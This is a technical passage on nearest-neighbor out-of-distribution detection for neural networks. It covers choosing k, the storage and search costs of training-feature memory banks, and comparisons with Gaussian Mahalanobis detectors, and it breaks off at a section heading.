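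These results are compatible. The digits and house numbers come from fairly clean collections, and many handwritten digits have a near-duplicate in the training set, so a familiar digit's nearest neighbor is often extremely close. A larger k would lose that advantage. But an operator who hasn't inspected the training data can't assume it is clean, and Bahri and colleagues found that a larger k did little harm. That makes k = 10 a safer default than k = 1 for a memory bank of a few thousand examples or more, provided that every class has at least 10 examples.

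Within one dataset, the method seems fairly tolerant of different values of k. Wang and colleagues saw little change over a fivefold range, and Bahri and colleagues measured a steady but small decline. Normalizing the features can matter far more than the choice of k. Across datasets, k needs more care, because values that worked well range from 1 to 1,000.

### Why the best k shrinks with the memory bank

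The fall from 1,000 to 10 follows from the ratio k/n in the density formula. Around a typical familiar input, the ball that reaches the 1,000th neighbor contains 1,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or 0.078%. If the operator keeps a random 1% of the images, about 12,800 remain, and roughly ten of them are inside the same ball. The tenth neighbor in the small bank is therefore about as far away as the 1,000th in the full one. If n' is the size of the smaller bank, the matching k' satisfies

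$$\frac{k'}{n'} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad k' = 1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

Sun and colleagues applied this rule in their main experiments, and the sweep results are roughly consistent with it. The values tested on either side of 10 were 1 and 20, and those on either side of 1,000 were 500 and 3,000, so the true optimum could lie anywhere within those ranges.

Reducing k in proportion to the bank size n preserves the radius of the ball, and therefore the bias, but increases the variance. With ten intrinsic dimensions, the distance varies randomly by about 0.3% for k = 1,000 and 3% for k = 10. Even 3% is small if unfamiliar inputs are much farther away than familiar ones, which may be why FPR95 hardly changed with the smaller bank.

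Setting k near the square root of n, which suits density estimation, would give 1,132 for the full bank and 113 for the 1% bank. The first is close to the best value, but on the 1% bank, k = 10 did better than k = 100 in the sweep. One explanation is that detection needs only a ball of suitable size relative to the classes and the gaps between them, not an accurate density. Removing images at random doesn't change how far the classes extend or how far apart they are.

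If that explanation is right, an operator who doubles the number of images in every class should double k. Adding new classes in a different part of the feature space wouldn't change how many stored examples lie within a given distance of those in the old classes, so k could stay the same. In practice, the network would need retraining to recognize the new classes, which would change all the distances. The proportional rule is therefore reliable only for one network and one set of classes, and can't be used to scale k from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

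### The k-th distance or the average

Sun and colleagues also tried averaging the distances to all k nearest neighbors. With the full ImageNet bank and the best k for each version, averaging worked about as well as the k-th distance alone. They prefer the k-th distance because their theorem applies to it directly.

A short calculation shows why the two versions often agree. If density is even around an input and the data have d intrinsic dimensions, the distance to the j-th neighbor grows as $j^{1/d}$. For large k, the average of the k distances is then

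$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \approx \frac{d}{d+1}\, r_k$$

In ten dimensions, the average distance to the k nearest neighbors is about 91% of the distance to the k-th neighbor for every such input. Multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so both versions flag nearly the same inputs once each has its own threshold. The best k may still differ, because the averaged version needs a k about 2.6 times as large to describe a region of the same size. For example, the average distance to the 1,000 nearest neighbors is about equal to the distance to the 386th.

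The k-th distance and the average distance diverge when the k neighbors come from separate groups. If a member of the class of 40 has 40 neighbors at distance 0.4 and ten at 0.9, its 50th distance is 0.9 but its average is only 0.5. The average is never larger than the k-th distance, so its threshold will also be lower, but with a threshold of 0.6, for example, the detector would still accept these members.

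Averaging is more sensitive to bad data than using the k-th distance. If an unfamiliar input's 50 nearest neighbors are 25 near-copies of a corrupted image at distance 0.2 and 25 other images at 0.9, the 50th distance is 0.9 but the average is 0.55, so a detector that averages would accept the input. Averaging therefore suits a clean memory bank with some rare classes, while the k-th distance suits one with many bad examples and classes of similar size.

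### Choosing k without real unfamiliar inputs

For an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier, an operator can set aside some labeled examples and pick the k that classifies them most accurately. Niihori and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when only normal data are available. The threshold makes the detector refuse about 5% of held-out familiar inputs at every k, so the operator can't use those inputs to tell which k is better at catching unfamiliar ones.

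Synthetic outliers can stand in for the missing examples. An operator can make them from noise, by averaging two familiar images, or by cutting an image into squares and shuffling them. The selection then takes three steps:

1. Pass held-out familiar images and synthetic outliers through the network.
2. For each candidate k, set the threshold on the familiar images and measure the share of outliers that the detector accepts.
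3. Keep the k with the lowest share.

Sun and colleagues chose their three values of k with a validation method published by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich in 2019. On ImageNet, the chosen value of 1,000 also worked best, among the values tested, on real unfamiliar photographs. That is encouraging, but the result comes from only one network and four collections of images.

The procedure can fail if the outliers are too easy to detect. Suppose every noise image has a distance score of at least 1.2 at every k, while familiar images score below 0.7. The detector then catches all the noise at any k, so the test gives no reason to prefer one value. Outliers can also be too similar to familiar images. The average of two cat photographs may still look like a cat, and choosing k to flag such images could lead the detector to flag ordinary cat photographs too.

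Synthetic outliers can be a poor guide to k when they land in a different part of the feature space from the inputs that arrive in use. Outliers close to stray training images favor a larger k, which discounts the strays, but that k may not suit real unfamiliar inputs that fall just outside a large class. If the held-out familiar set contains few members of rare classes, the procedure may also pick a k that makes the detector reject all of them. Bahri and colleagues did not tune k because tuning would require validation outliers similar enough to the unknown test inputs, and they assumed that no such data existed. A reasonable compromise is to run the test with several kinds of outliers. If the best k varies widely among them, it depends more on the choice of outliers than on the network.

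Niihori and colleagues describe an established heuristic that needs no outliers. It computes an anomaly score for several values of k and, for each input, keeps the highest. Since distances grow with k, it first adjusts them:

$$a_k = \ln r_k - \frac{\ln k}{d}$$

The correction works because, in a region of even density, $r_k$ grows as $k^{1/d}$. The formula subtracts exactly the resulting growth in $\ln r_k$, so no k has a built-in advantage.

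In network features, the result depends on which dimension the operator uses for d. With ten intrinsic dimensions, raising k from 1 to 50 increases $\ln r_k$ by about 0.39. The formula subtracts all of this increase if d is 10, but only 0.008 if d is 512, the number of features, in which case the heuristic will choose the largest k on the list for almost every input. For any d, the operator has to set the threshold using familiar inputs scored in the same way, because taking the highest of several scores raises theirs too.

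### A different k for each class

A single k can't suit both a class of 40 examples and one of 5,000. Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose k separately for each class, though they use it to set an angle instead of a distance score. Their detector draws a cone from the center of a class toward each of its training examples. The cone is wide enough to include that example's k-th nearest neighbor in the class, measured by angle. Its length depends on how far the familiar examples inside it extend. The detector accepts a new input that falls inside any cone.

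The starting point for k is a quarter of the class. In two dimensions, a quarter of an evenly spread class fills an angle of 90 degrees, which Vapsi and colleagues chose as the widest they would allow. They then multiply by a factor that depends on the number of examples N and the number of feature dimensions d:

$$k = \frac{N}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \ln(N/d)}$$

Another factor adjusts for how tightly the class is packed, compared with artificial points spread evenly over the same range. Before that adjustment, a class of 5,000 examples with 512 features gets k = 381, or 7.6% of the class, and a class of 500 gets the maximum of 125, or 25%. The smaller class gets a larger share, as with the 2022 values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but here it also gets a smaller k. The formula fails when a class has far fewer examples than features. With 500 examples and 2,048 features, one of its factors is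 negative.

Vapsi and colleagues also tested fixed values of k on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FPR95 dropped sharply as k increased from very small values, reached a minimum and then rose slowly. The adaptive rule came close to that minimum on both datasets without using any OOD data. A very small k probably fails here because it makes the cones narrow, which leaves gaps between them where familiar inputs can fall. Plain neighbor distance doesn't use cones, so the sharp drop doesn't show that k = 1 is a bad choice for it.

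With a contrastively trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the cones had an average FPR95 of 36.1%, compared with 46.3% for neighbor distance. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 15.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive k, because the cones also use class centers and a separate distance limit in each direction. Vapsi and colleagues set those limits using both the training images and the familiar test images, which may have helped the cones.

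Plain neighbor distance could use a separate k for each class too. The detector would search each class using that class's k, divide the distance by the class's typical value, and keep the smallest result. For the class of 40, k = 10 would keep the search inside the class and still ignore up to nine strays. But the typical distance would be a rough estimate, since it would come from only 40 examples, so the detector could still refuse noticeably more or fewer members of that class than the operator intended.

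## Storing and searching the training features: costs from 2018 to 2026

Neighbor distance requires no extra training, but it involves storing the features of every training example and searching them for every new input. The storage and computation both grow in proportion to the size of the training set. Both are small for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet the stored features take up about a hundred times as much space as the network that produced them.

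### The arithmetic for ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 turns each one into 2,048 penultimate features. At four bytes per number, an image takes 8,192 bytes, and the full memory bank takes

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 2{,}048 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 10.5 \text{ GB}$$

Comparing a new input with one stored vector takes 2,048 multiplications, one per feature, so comparing it with all of them takes 2.6 billion. The network's forward pass, which turns an image into features and class scores, takes roughly 4 billion. An exact search therefore increases the arithmetic needed to classify an image by about two thirds.

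| Stored data | Size | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet features (ResNet-50) | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| 1% of the ImageNet features | 105 MB | 26 million |
| All CIFAR-10 features (ResNet-18) | 102 MB | 26 million |
| ImageNet class means and one covariance matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |

The last row shows the storage for a Gaussian detector, which keeps 1,000 class means (8 MB) and one matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers (17 MB). This size depends on the number of classes and features, so ten times as many training images would not change it. The figure of 6 million multiplications assumes efficient code that transforms the 1,000 means in advance, then transforms each new input's features once with the matrix and compares the result with those means.

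Counts of multiplications omit the time it takes to read the memory bank. A search for a single image has to read all 10.5 GB, which takes about 10 milliseconds at a terabyte per second, a typical speed for a fast graphics card. A system that handles many images at once can read each stored vector once and compare it with all of them, but one that receives a single image at a time has to read the whole bank for each image.

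Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbors classifier of 2018 needed more storage and computation for its size because it searched the training data at every layer. Early layers often output far more numbers than the penultimate one. A layer that produces 64 maps of 16 by 16 numbers has 16,384 features per image, which takes 3.3 GB for 50,000 images, or 32 times the CIFAR-10 figure in the table.

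### Exact and approximate search

An exact scan computes the distance to every stored vector and keeps the k smallest. Approximate methods skip most of the vectors to save time or shorten them to save memory, but they may miss some true neighbors.

Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each vector a short code that vectors with similar directions often share. In a simple version, the system draws random directions, and each bit of the code records whether the vector points toward or away from one of them. Two vectors θ degrees apart have the same value for a given bit with probability 1 − θ/180. With 16 bits, vectors 20 degrees apart have the same code 15% of the time, and vectors 80 degrees apart only 0.008% of the time.

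The system files the stored vectors in a table by code and compares a new input only with those that share its code. A single table would miss most close neighbors, so the system builds several, each with its own random directions. With 20 tables, the probability of finding a stored vector is 96% if it lies 20 degrees from the input and 0.16% if it lies 80 degrees away. At 37 degrees the probability is only 40%, so the operator has to choose the code length and number of tables to suit the angles at which true neighbors lie.

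An inverted-list index first groups the memory bank into clusters. With ImageNet's vectors sorted into 1,000 clusters, the system can compare a new input with the 1,000 cluster centers and then search only the ten nearest clusters. This takes about 13,800 comparisons, roughly 1% of a full scan, but the search misses neighbors that lie just across the border in an unsearched cluster.

A neighbor graph links each stored vector to a few dozen others close to it. The search starts at one vector, follows links to vectors closer to the new input, and keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far. It stops when no link improves the list. The list has to hold at least k vectors, so the search is much slower with k = 1,000 than with k = 1. The graph also uses slightly more memory than the bank alone, since 64 four-byte links add about 3% to the size of an ImageNet vector.

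Product quantization, a common compression method, saves memory by cutting each vector into blocks, for example 64 blocks of 32 numbers. It clusters the blocks at each position to find 256 typical ones, then stores only the one-byte index of the typical block closest to each original. This shrinks each ImageNet vector from 8,192 bytes to 64, and the whole bank to 82 MB. Operators often combine compression with inverted lists.

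Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that approximate search takes only milliseconds even with billions of images. In their experiments, they used Faiss, a search library from Johnson's group, but with an index that scans every stored vector. Their accuracy figures therefore include no approximation error, so readers can't tell from them how much accuracy an approximate index would lose.

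### What approximation does to the threshold

Hashing, inverted lists and neighbor graphs compare the input with only some of the stored vectors. If the system computes true distances to those vectors, it can overstate the k-th distance but never understate it, because it replaces any neighbor it misses with one at least as far away.

For example, suppose the four nearest stored vectors are at distances 0.30, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.47, and k = 3. The exact score is 0.40. If the search misses the vector at 0.34, the third vector it finds is at 0.47, so the score rises to 0.47.

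An operator who sets the threshold with an exact scan and then switches to one of these indexes will therefore refuse more familiar inputs than intended. Computing the held-out familiar distances with the same index and settings raises the threshold to match, so the detector again refuses about 5% of familiar inputs. The higher threshold may let through some unfamiliar inputs that the exact detector would have caught, unless the index overstates their distances too.

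Missing some neighbors should cause little error when k is large. If an index finds a random 95% of the true neighbors, the 1,000th distance it returns is the distance to about the 1,053rd true neighbor. In data with ten intrinsic dimensions, that is only 0.5% longer than the correct distance. With k = 1, the index misses the nearest neighbor in one search out of 20, and the second-nearest is typically about 7% farther away. Misses aren't always random, though. For an input near the border between two clusters, the index can miss all the neighbors on one side.

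Compressing the vectors can make a measured distance too small or too large, because the system measures the distance to a simplified copy of each vector. Calibrating with the same index still corrects the false alarm rate, but it can't remove the random error in individual scores. Some systems use the compressed vectors to find candidates and then compute exact distances from the originals, which they have to keep on disk.

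### Measured times in 2022 and 2026

Sun and colleagues timed several detectors on a network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. Maximum softmax probability, which adds almost nothing to the forward pass, took 7.04 milliseconds per image. Neighbor distance took 10.31 milliseconds with the full memory bank and 7.04 with a random 1% of it. A Gaussian detector using Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 milliseconds.

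The full search added 3.27 milliseconds, or 46%, which is consistent with the number of multiplications. Reading 10.5 GB in that time would require more than three terabytes per second, so Sun and colleagues probably searched for many images at once. The delay should be longer in a system that handles images one at a time.

The Gaussian figure is harder to explain, since efficient code needs only 1/400 as many multiplications as an exact search. Code that applies the full matrix separately for each of the 1,000 classes needs 4.2 billion multiplications, which may explain part of the time.

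A later measurement reversed the order. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) timed detectors on a single graphics card, again with a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and counted only the time after the forward pass. Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian score, took about 0.01 milliseconds per image. Neighbor distance took 0.34 milliseconds, about 34 times as long, even though its listed storage of 105 MB corresponds to only a 1% sample of the training data. The 2022 timing therefore does not show that Gaussian scores are inherently slow.

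The two studies' neighbor search times don't agree well either. If search time grew in proportion to the bank, the 2026 figure would imply 34 milliseconds for all of ImageNet, ten times what Sun and colleagues measured. Small searches have fixed overheads, and hardware, batch size and code all affect search time, so an operator would do better to time the search on the intended system than to rely on a published number.

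When a system scores each image once, a 0.34-millisecond search adds little to a forward pass of several milliseconds. Search time matters more when the system scores many versions of the same image, as Lindner and colleagues do to straighten rotated images. For 500 versions, an exact search of all ImageNet features at 3.27 milliseconds each would take 1.6 seconds, in addition to the 500 forward passes.

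### Keeping a random sample

The way to shrink the bank with the least computation is to discard most of it at random. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet features, which cut storage from 10.5 GB to 105 MB, and reduced k to 10 to match. Average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18% on the contrastively trained ResNet-50, and fell slightly, from 54.68% to 54.32%, on the ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

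Yang and colleagues found much larger losses. They tested neighbor distance on three ImageNet networks (a ResNet-50 and two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches) and averaged AUROC over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

| Network | 1% of the training data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 44.8% | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 83.6% | 71.4% | 85.9% |

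One possible cause is k. A 1% sample has about 13 images per class, so if k stayed at 50, for example, every input's neighbors would have to come from at least three or four classes. But this would do the most damage at 1%, and both transformers did worst at 10%. Yang and colleagues blame hubs, which are near neighbors of very many inputs, and suggest that intermediate amounts of data can hurt distance-based methods. They may be right, but a 12-point drop in AUROC after a tenfold increase in data is odd, and the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general property of transformers.

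In the same test, a Gaussian score on normalized features lost at most 1.4 points when the data shrank to 1%. A mean and a covariance matrix summarize the whole sample, so random changes in individual examples affect them less. The 2022 result is still good evidence that subsampling can work, but it covers one architecture. An operator with a different network should compare the sample with the full bank on held-out familiar images and a few kinds of synthetic outliers before deleting anything.

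Random sampling is also risky for rare classes. If a class has 40 training examples, the chance that a 1% sample includes none of them is $0.99^{40}$, or 67%. The nearest stored features to any new member of the class would then belong to other classes, and the detector might flag every member as unfamiliar. A 10% sample would miss the class only 1.5% of the time, but it would keep just four of the examples on average.

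This problem is hard to see on ImageNet because its classes are similar in size. Most have 1,300 images, and a 1% sample has about a two-in-a-million chance of missing any given one of these classes entirely. But roughly one in six of them would keep fewer than ten images, too few for all the neighbors to come from the same class when k = 10. Neighbors from closely related classes may limit the harm.

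To protect a class of 40, an operator can sample each class separately and keep every example of the smallest ones. Forty ImageNet vectors take only 330 kilobytes. Reducing k in proportion to the sample size doesn't help such a class, because an operator who chose k = 10 for the full bank to protect it would need k = 0.1 for a 1% sample, and k can't be less than 1. Sampling by class requires class labels, and it won't protect a rare variety within a large class, such as night photographs among mostly daytime ones.

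### Choosing which features to keep

Industrial inspection systems may need to select which features to store even when the dataset is small, because a detector that locates defects extracts features from every patch of an image. With a grid of 28 by 28 patches, 200 photographs of flawless parts produce 156,800 vectors. PatchCore, an inspection method published in 2022, keeps a subset of these vectors called a coreset. *Domain-independent detection of known anomalies* (Bühler, Fehrenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes PatchCore's anomaly score as the distance between a test embedding and the coreset.

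PatchCore selects the coreset greedily:

1. Start with one stored vector.
2. Find the vector that is farthest from its nearest selected vector, and add it to the selection.
3. Repeat until the coreset has the desired size.

This procedure, also known as greedy k-center, is designed to cover every familiar region. The largest distance from any discarded vector to the coreset is at most twice the smallest achievable with a coreset of that size. A rare class far from the others is therefore certain to be represented early, whereas a random sample might miss it.

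Greedy selection also favors corrupted examples that lie far from the rest of the data. Suppose 1,000 familiar embeddings lie within 1 unit of each other, and one corrupted image is 10 units away. If the procedure starts with a familiar embedding, it always picks the corrupted image second. A random 1% sample would include that image about 1% of the time. Greedy selection therefore suits clean training data, such as photographs of parts that someone has already inspected.

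It also changes what the score means. The selected vectors are spread fairly evenly over the familiar region, regardless of how crowded each part was originally, so the distance to the k-th nearest one mainly measures how far an input lies outside the region and no longer estimates density. With so few vectors left in each part, a small k makes the most sense.

Facility location selects vectors that make the average distance from a familiar example to its nearest selected vector as small as possible. One remote example contributes little to an average over thousands, so this method rarely selects it. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, compared several ways of choosing about 100 reference images. Their AUROC figures were:

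| Selection | CIFAR-10 as familiar data | SVHN as familiar data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.23% | 94.43% | 86.83% |
| Random within groups (stratified) | 79.42% | 94.63% | 87.02% |
| Facility location | 80.33% | 95.30% | 87.82% |
| Greedy k-center | 80.73% | 80.43% | 80.58% |

Greedy selection was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and far behind on SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the poor SVHN result to outliers at the edge of the familiar data. This explanation fits the example above, but two datasets are too few to show how often the problem occurs. Facility location beat random selection by only one point.

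These results may not carry over to a classifier's embeddings. Li and colleagues described each image with two numbers computed from the noise predictions of a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. A hundred points can cover a region far better in two dimensions than in hundreds of dimensions. The selection also needs a larger pool of familiar images to choose from, so it reduces storage but doesn't remove the need to collect data.

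### Replacing examples with cluster centers

Clustering replaces groups of stored examples with averages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses NNK-Means to detect unfamiliar text. Ordinary k-means assigns each training example to a single center, whereas NNK-Means approximates each example by a weighted combination of several nearby centers, with no negative weights, and adjusts the centers to make the approximations accurate. The method flags an input as unfamiliar if no such combination reproduces its embedding well.

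On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, NNK-Means stored 2,000 centers, 87% fewer than the 15,000 examples stored for neighbor distance. Its AUROC was 98.2%, compared with 97.9% for neighbor distance, and it scored the test set in 0.60 seconds instead of 7.01. Much of that advantage seems to come from clustering in general, since ordinary k-means also reached 97.9% and took 0.72 seconds. On newsgroup posts, k-means beat NNK-Means in two of three settings.

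The absolute saving is also modest, because 15,000 embeddings take only 46 MB at 768 features per text, a common size for such models. The same percentage saving would matter far more for a bank of several gigabytes, but finding the centers would also take much longer.

Gulati and colleagues also tested a version that removes centers few training examples use. On the newsgroup posts, it kept fewer than 100 centers with an AUROC comparable to or better than that of 2,000. However, this method could remove the centers that represent rare classes, since few training examples use them. A variant with a separate set of centers for each class would protect rare classes, but on CLINC150 it took about 86 seconds, twelve times as long as neighbor distance, because the code processed the classes one after another.

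A cluster center also can't be shown to a user as a training example, because it is an average of several texts. A system that explains a refusal by showing the nearest training examples, as Luengo and Herrera propose, would have to keep the original texts or choose a real one to represent each center.

### The case against a memory bank

Yang and colleagues argue that a detector doesn't need a stored collection of training features. Their method, CORE, splits an input's features into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it. For each class, it stores the average direction of the remainders from some training examples. It compares a new input's remainder with the stored direction for its predicted class and combines the result with the energy score.

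For ImageNet, the detector stores 1,000 directions of 2,048 numbers each, or 8 MB. The comparison takes less than 0.001 milliseconds because it uses one stored direction rather than thousands of examples. Yang and colleagues contrast this with an index of about 10 GB for the full training set. However, they timed the neighbor-distance method on a 1% sample, which takes up 105 MB.

On a server, 105 MB is trivial and even 10.5 GB fits in ordinary memory, so storage alone gives little reason to give up neighbor distance. On a phone or a camera, a 105 MB bank would roughly double the space needed for a ResNet-50, so a detector of a few megabytes has an advantage if it is accurate enough.

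### Retraining and access to the data

Retraining the network changes its features, so distances between new features and old ones are meaningless. The operator then has to recompute the whole bank, rebuild any index and set a new threshold. Recomputing ImageNet's features takes about two and a half hours at 7.04 milliseconds per image. That is short compared with training. Sun and colleagues' contrastive network went through the data 700 times, and each training pass takes more computation than a forward pass. But a system that receives frequent small updates has to repeat the work after each one.

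If the network stays the same, an operator can add the embeddings of new familiar inputs to the bank, or delete those of bad examples, without any training. One addition is rarely enough, because a new kind of familiar input needs at least k stored examples nearby. Adding data also generally shortens distances, so the operator should recalculate the threshold from time to time.

Someone who downloads a finished network often gets the weights without the training data. Gaussian detectors and CORE also need training examples, but only once, and the publisher could include a file of 8 or 25 MB with the network. A full memory bank is much larger and may reveal something about the training examples, which matters for medical images or private messages.

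An operator can instead build the bank from a substitute, such as familiar inputs they have collected. The score then measures resemblance to the substitute. If the substitute includes classes the network never learned, the detector will accept inputs from those classes even though the network can't classify them correctly.

A substitute that differs from the inputs in use can also make the detector much less accurate. Methods such as PatchCore reach nearly perfect results on a standard inspection dataset when the normal images show the same object as the test images. Bühler and colleagues took the normal images from other objects and tested for similar kinds of damage on a new one. PatchCore's average AUROC was 71.7% with one network and 62.5% with another. Some new objects also scored much higher overall than the old ones, so a threshold set on the old objects would have flagged many flawless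 parts. Bühler and colleagues concluded that their own methods still needed some labeled images of the new object to set a usable threshold.

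## Neighbor distance against Gaussian models, 2018 to 2026

A Gaussian detector stores the mean of each class and one covariance matrix instead of a memory bank, and it flags inputs far from every mean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed this detector for neural network features. Sun and colleagues reported in 2022 that neighbor distance clearly outperformed it. In 2025, Müller and Hein normalized the features for the Gaussian detector as well, and it outperformed neighbor distance.

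### How the Gaussian detector works

The detector assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. Let $z_i$ be the features of training example i, $y_i$ its class, $N_c$ the number of examples in class c, and N the total. The class means and the shared covariance matrix are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T$$

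The matrix records how much the features vary around their class means and which ones vary together. The score of a new input z is its smallest Mahalanobis distance to a class mean:

$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

This is a squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking. The inverse matrix rescales each direction by how much familiar features vary in it. For directions that vary independently, the distance is the sum of $a_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $a_j$ is the input's displacement from the mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. A displacement of 2 adds 1 to the distance where the standard deviation is 2, and 400 where it is 0.1. Each direction contributes 1 on average for the training examples, so their average distance from their own class means equals the number of features.

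The 2018 version repeats this at every layer. It finds the closest class, changes the input's pixels slightly to move it nearer to that class, and measures the distance again. A logistic regression then combines the layers' distances into one score. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, list this method among the detectors that need OOD examples for tuning. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since moved to using only the penultimate features, which leaves nothing to tune.

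A second assumption, made for a practical reason, is that all classes share one covariance matrix. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that a class with fewer examples than features yields a covariance matrix without an inverse. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so none of the separate matrices could be inverted, while the shared one is estimated from 1.28 million images. Separate matrices would also require an extra term in the score, because a widely spread class has a lower peak density than a compact one.

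The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical appeal because it leads to the kind of classifier an ordinary network uses. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, the term $z^T\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves a softmax over linear class scores. But an accurate classifier is no evidence that its features are Gaussian, because multiplying every class density by the same function of z would leave the class probabilities unchanged. The canceled term also matters a great deal for detection, because it is the one that grows as an input moves away from all the classes.

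### Class shapes that favor each method

The Gaussian model fails when a class's mean lies where the class has no members. Suppose the features of a class lie on a ring of radius 5 in two dimensions. The variance is 12.5 in each direction, so every member has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25/12.5 = 2, while an unfamiliar input at the center has a distance of 0. No threshold can reject the center and accept the ring. Neighbor distance can flag the center because it is 5 units from every stored example. A class with two separate groups, such as clocks with hands and digital clocks, causes the same problem if its mean falls in the gap between them.

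Plain neighbor distance has difficulty when a class spreads far in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose 100 stored examples form a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. With k = 10, the scores of two inputs are:

| Input | Neighbor distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 10 units to the right of the mean | about 3.7 | 4 |
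| Unfamiliar, 1 unit above the mean | about 1.2 | 100 |

The unfamiliar input is ten standard deviations from anything normal, but it sits above the crowded middle of the class, so many stored examples are nearby. The familiar input lies near the sparse end, where there are fewer. More data would correct the ranking. With 10,000 stored examples and k still 10, the distances would be about 0.1 for the familiar input and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. A class that varies in dozens of directions takes far more examples to fill in this way, whereas a covariance matrix needs only enough data to estimate the spread.

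Sehwag and colleagues found signs of this second shape in real features. They measured how well each direction, taken alone, separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The directions with the most variance separated them least well, and those directions dominate an unscaled distance. The experiment used distances to means, not to neighbors, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy neighbor distance loses, but neighbor distance gives those directions the same excessive weight.

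### The 2022 case for neighbors

Sun and colleagues objected to the Gaussian assumption. They applied the Henze-Zirkler test, which checks whether data in many dimensions could come from a Gaussian distribution, and rejected that hypothesis for each class at the 5% level.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Given enough examples, such a test rejects the Gaussian hypothesis even when the departure is slight, and a rejection doesn't show whether the departure harms detection. Sun and colleagues also don't say whether they tested normalized features. If they did, the hypothesis had to be false, because vectors that all have length 1 can't be exactly Gaussian.

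The detection results are stronger evidence. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, FPR95 averaged 54.68% with neighbor distance and 87.43% with Mahalanobis distance, and neighbor distance was better on all four OOD sets. On two scene datasets, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 42%, which is worse than chance. Sun and colleagues attribute its weakness on ImageNet to the larger number of classes and more complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible.

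With contrastive training, the Gaussian baseline was SSD+, the version of Sehwag and colleagues' detector that uses class labels in training. Neighbor distance had an average FPR95 of 38.47% on ImageNet, compared with 63.24% for SSD+, and was again better on every set. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 (11.07% against 16.52%), and SSD+ was slightly better there on images of house numbers.

The averages conceal a split result on the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. These are the FPR95 values:

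| OOD images | Neighbor distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 23.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.5% | 67.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Average | 29.2% | 37.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was better than neighbor distance on three of the five sets, and on two of those it let through less than a third as many unfamiliar images. Its average was worse because it did so badly on LSUN and Places365. An operator who expected inputs like the house numbers would have chosen Mahalanobis distance. Neighbor distance was more consistent, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

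### Which Gaussian baselines had normalized features

Neighbor distance used normalized features in all of these comparisons. Sun and colleagues don't state whether either Gaussian detector did, which matters because normalization alone lowered the FPR95 of neighbor distance by 61 points on their contrastive ImageNet network.

The ordinary Mahalanobis detector probably did not use normalized features. The 2018 algorithm uses the features as the network outputs them, and Müller and Hein say that, to their knowledge, earlier work had combined normalization with Mahalanobis distance only for networks also trained with normalized features.

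The 2022 test probably used normalized features for SSD+, since the algorithm that Sehwag and colleagues published divides each feature vector by its length before computing any means. SSD+'s errors in that test would also be surprisingly low without normalization. Its FPR95 was 57.2% on animals and plants and 36.4% on textures. On a similar contrastive ResNet-50, Müller and Hein measured an average FPR95 of 93.7% with raw features and 26.6% with normalized ones, across three far-OOD sets that included both kinds of images.

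SSD+ also differs from the 2018 detector in ways unrelated to feature length. It ignores the class labels when scoring and groups the training features with k-means instead. Sehwag and colleagues give each cluster its own covariance matrix, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes their method the same way, but Müller and Hein describe a version with one shared matrix. The 2022 comparison with SSD+ therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using neighbor distances instead of a Gaussian model.

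### Why varying feature lengths upset a shared Gaussian

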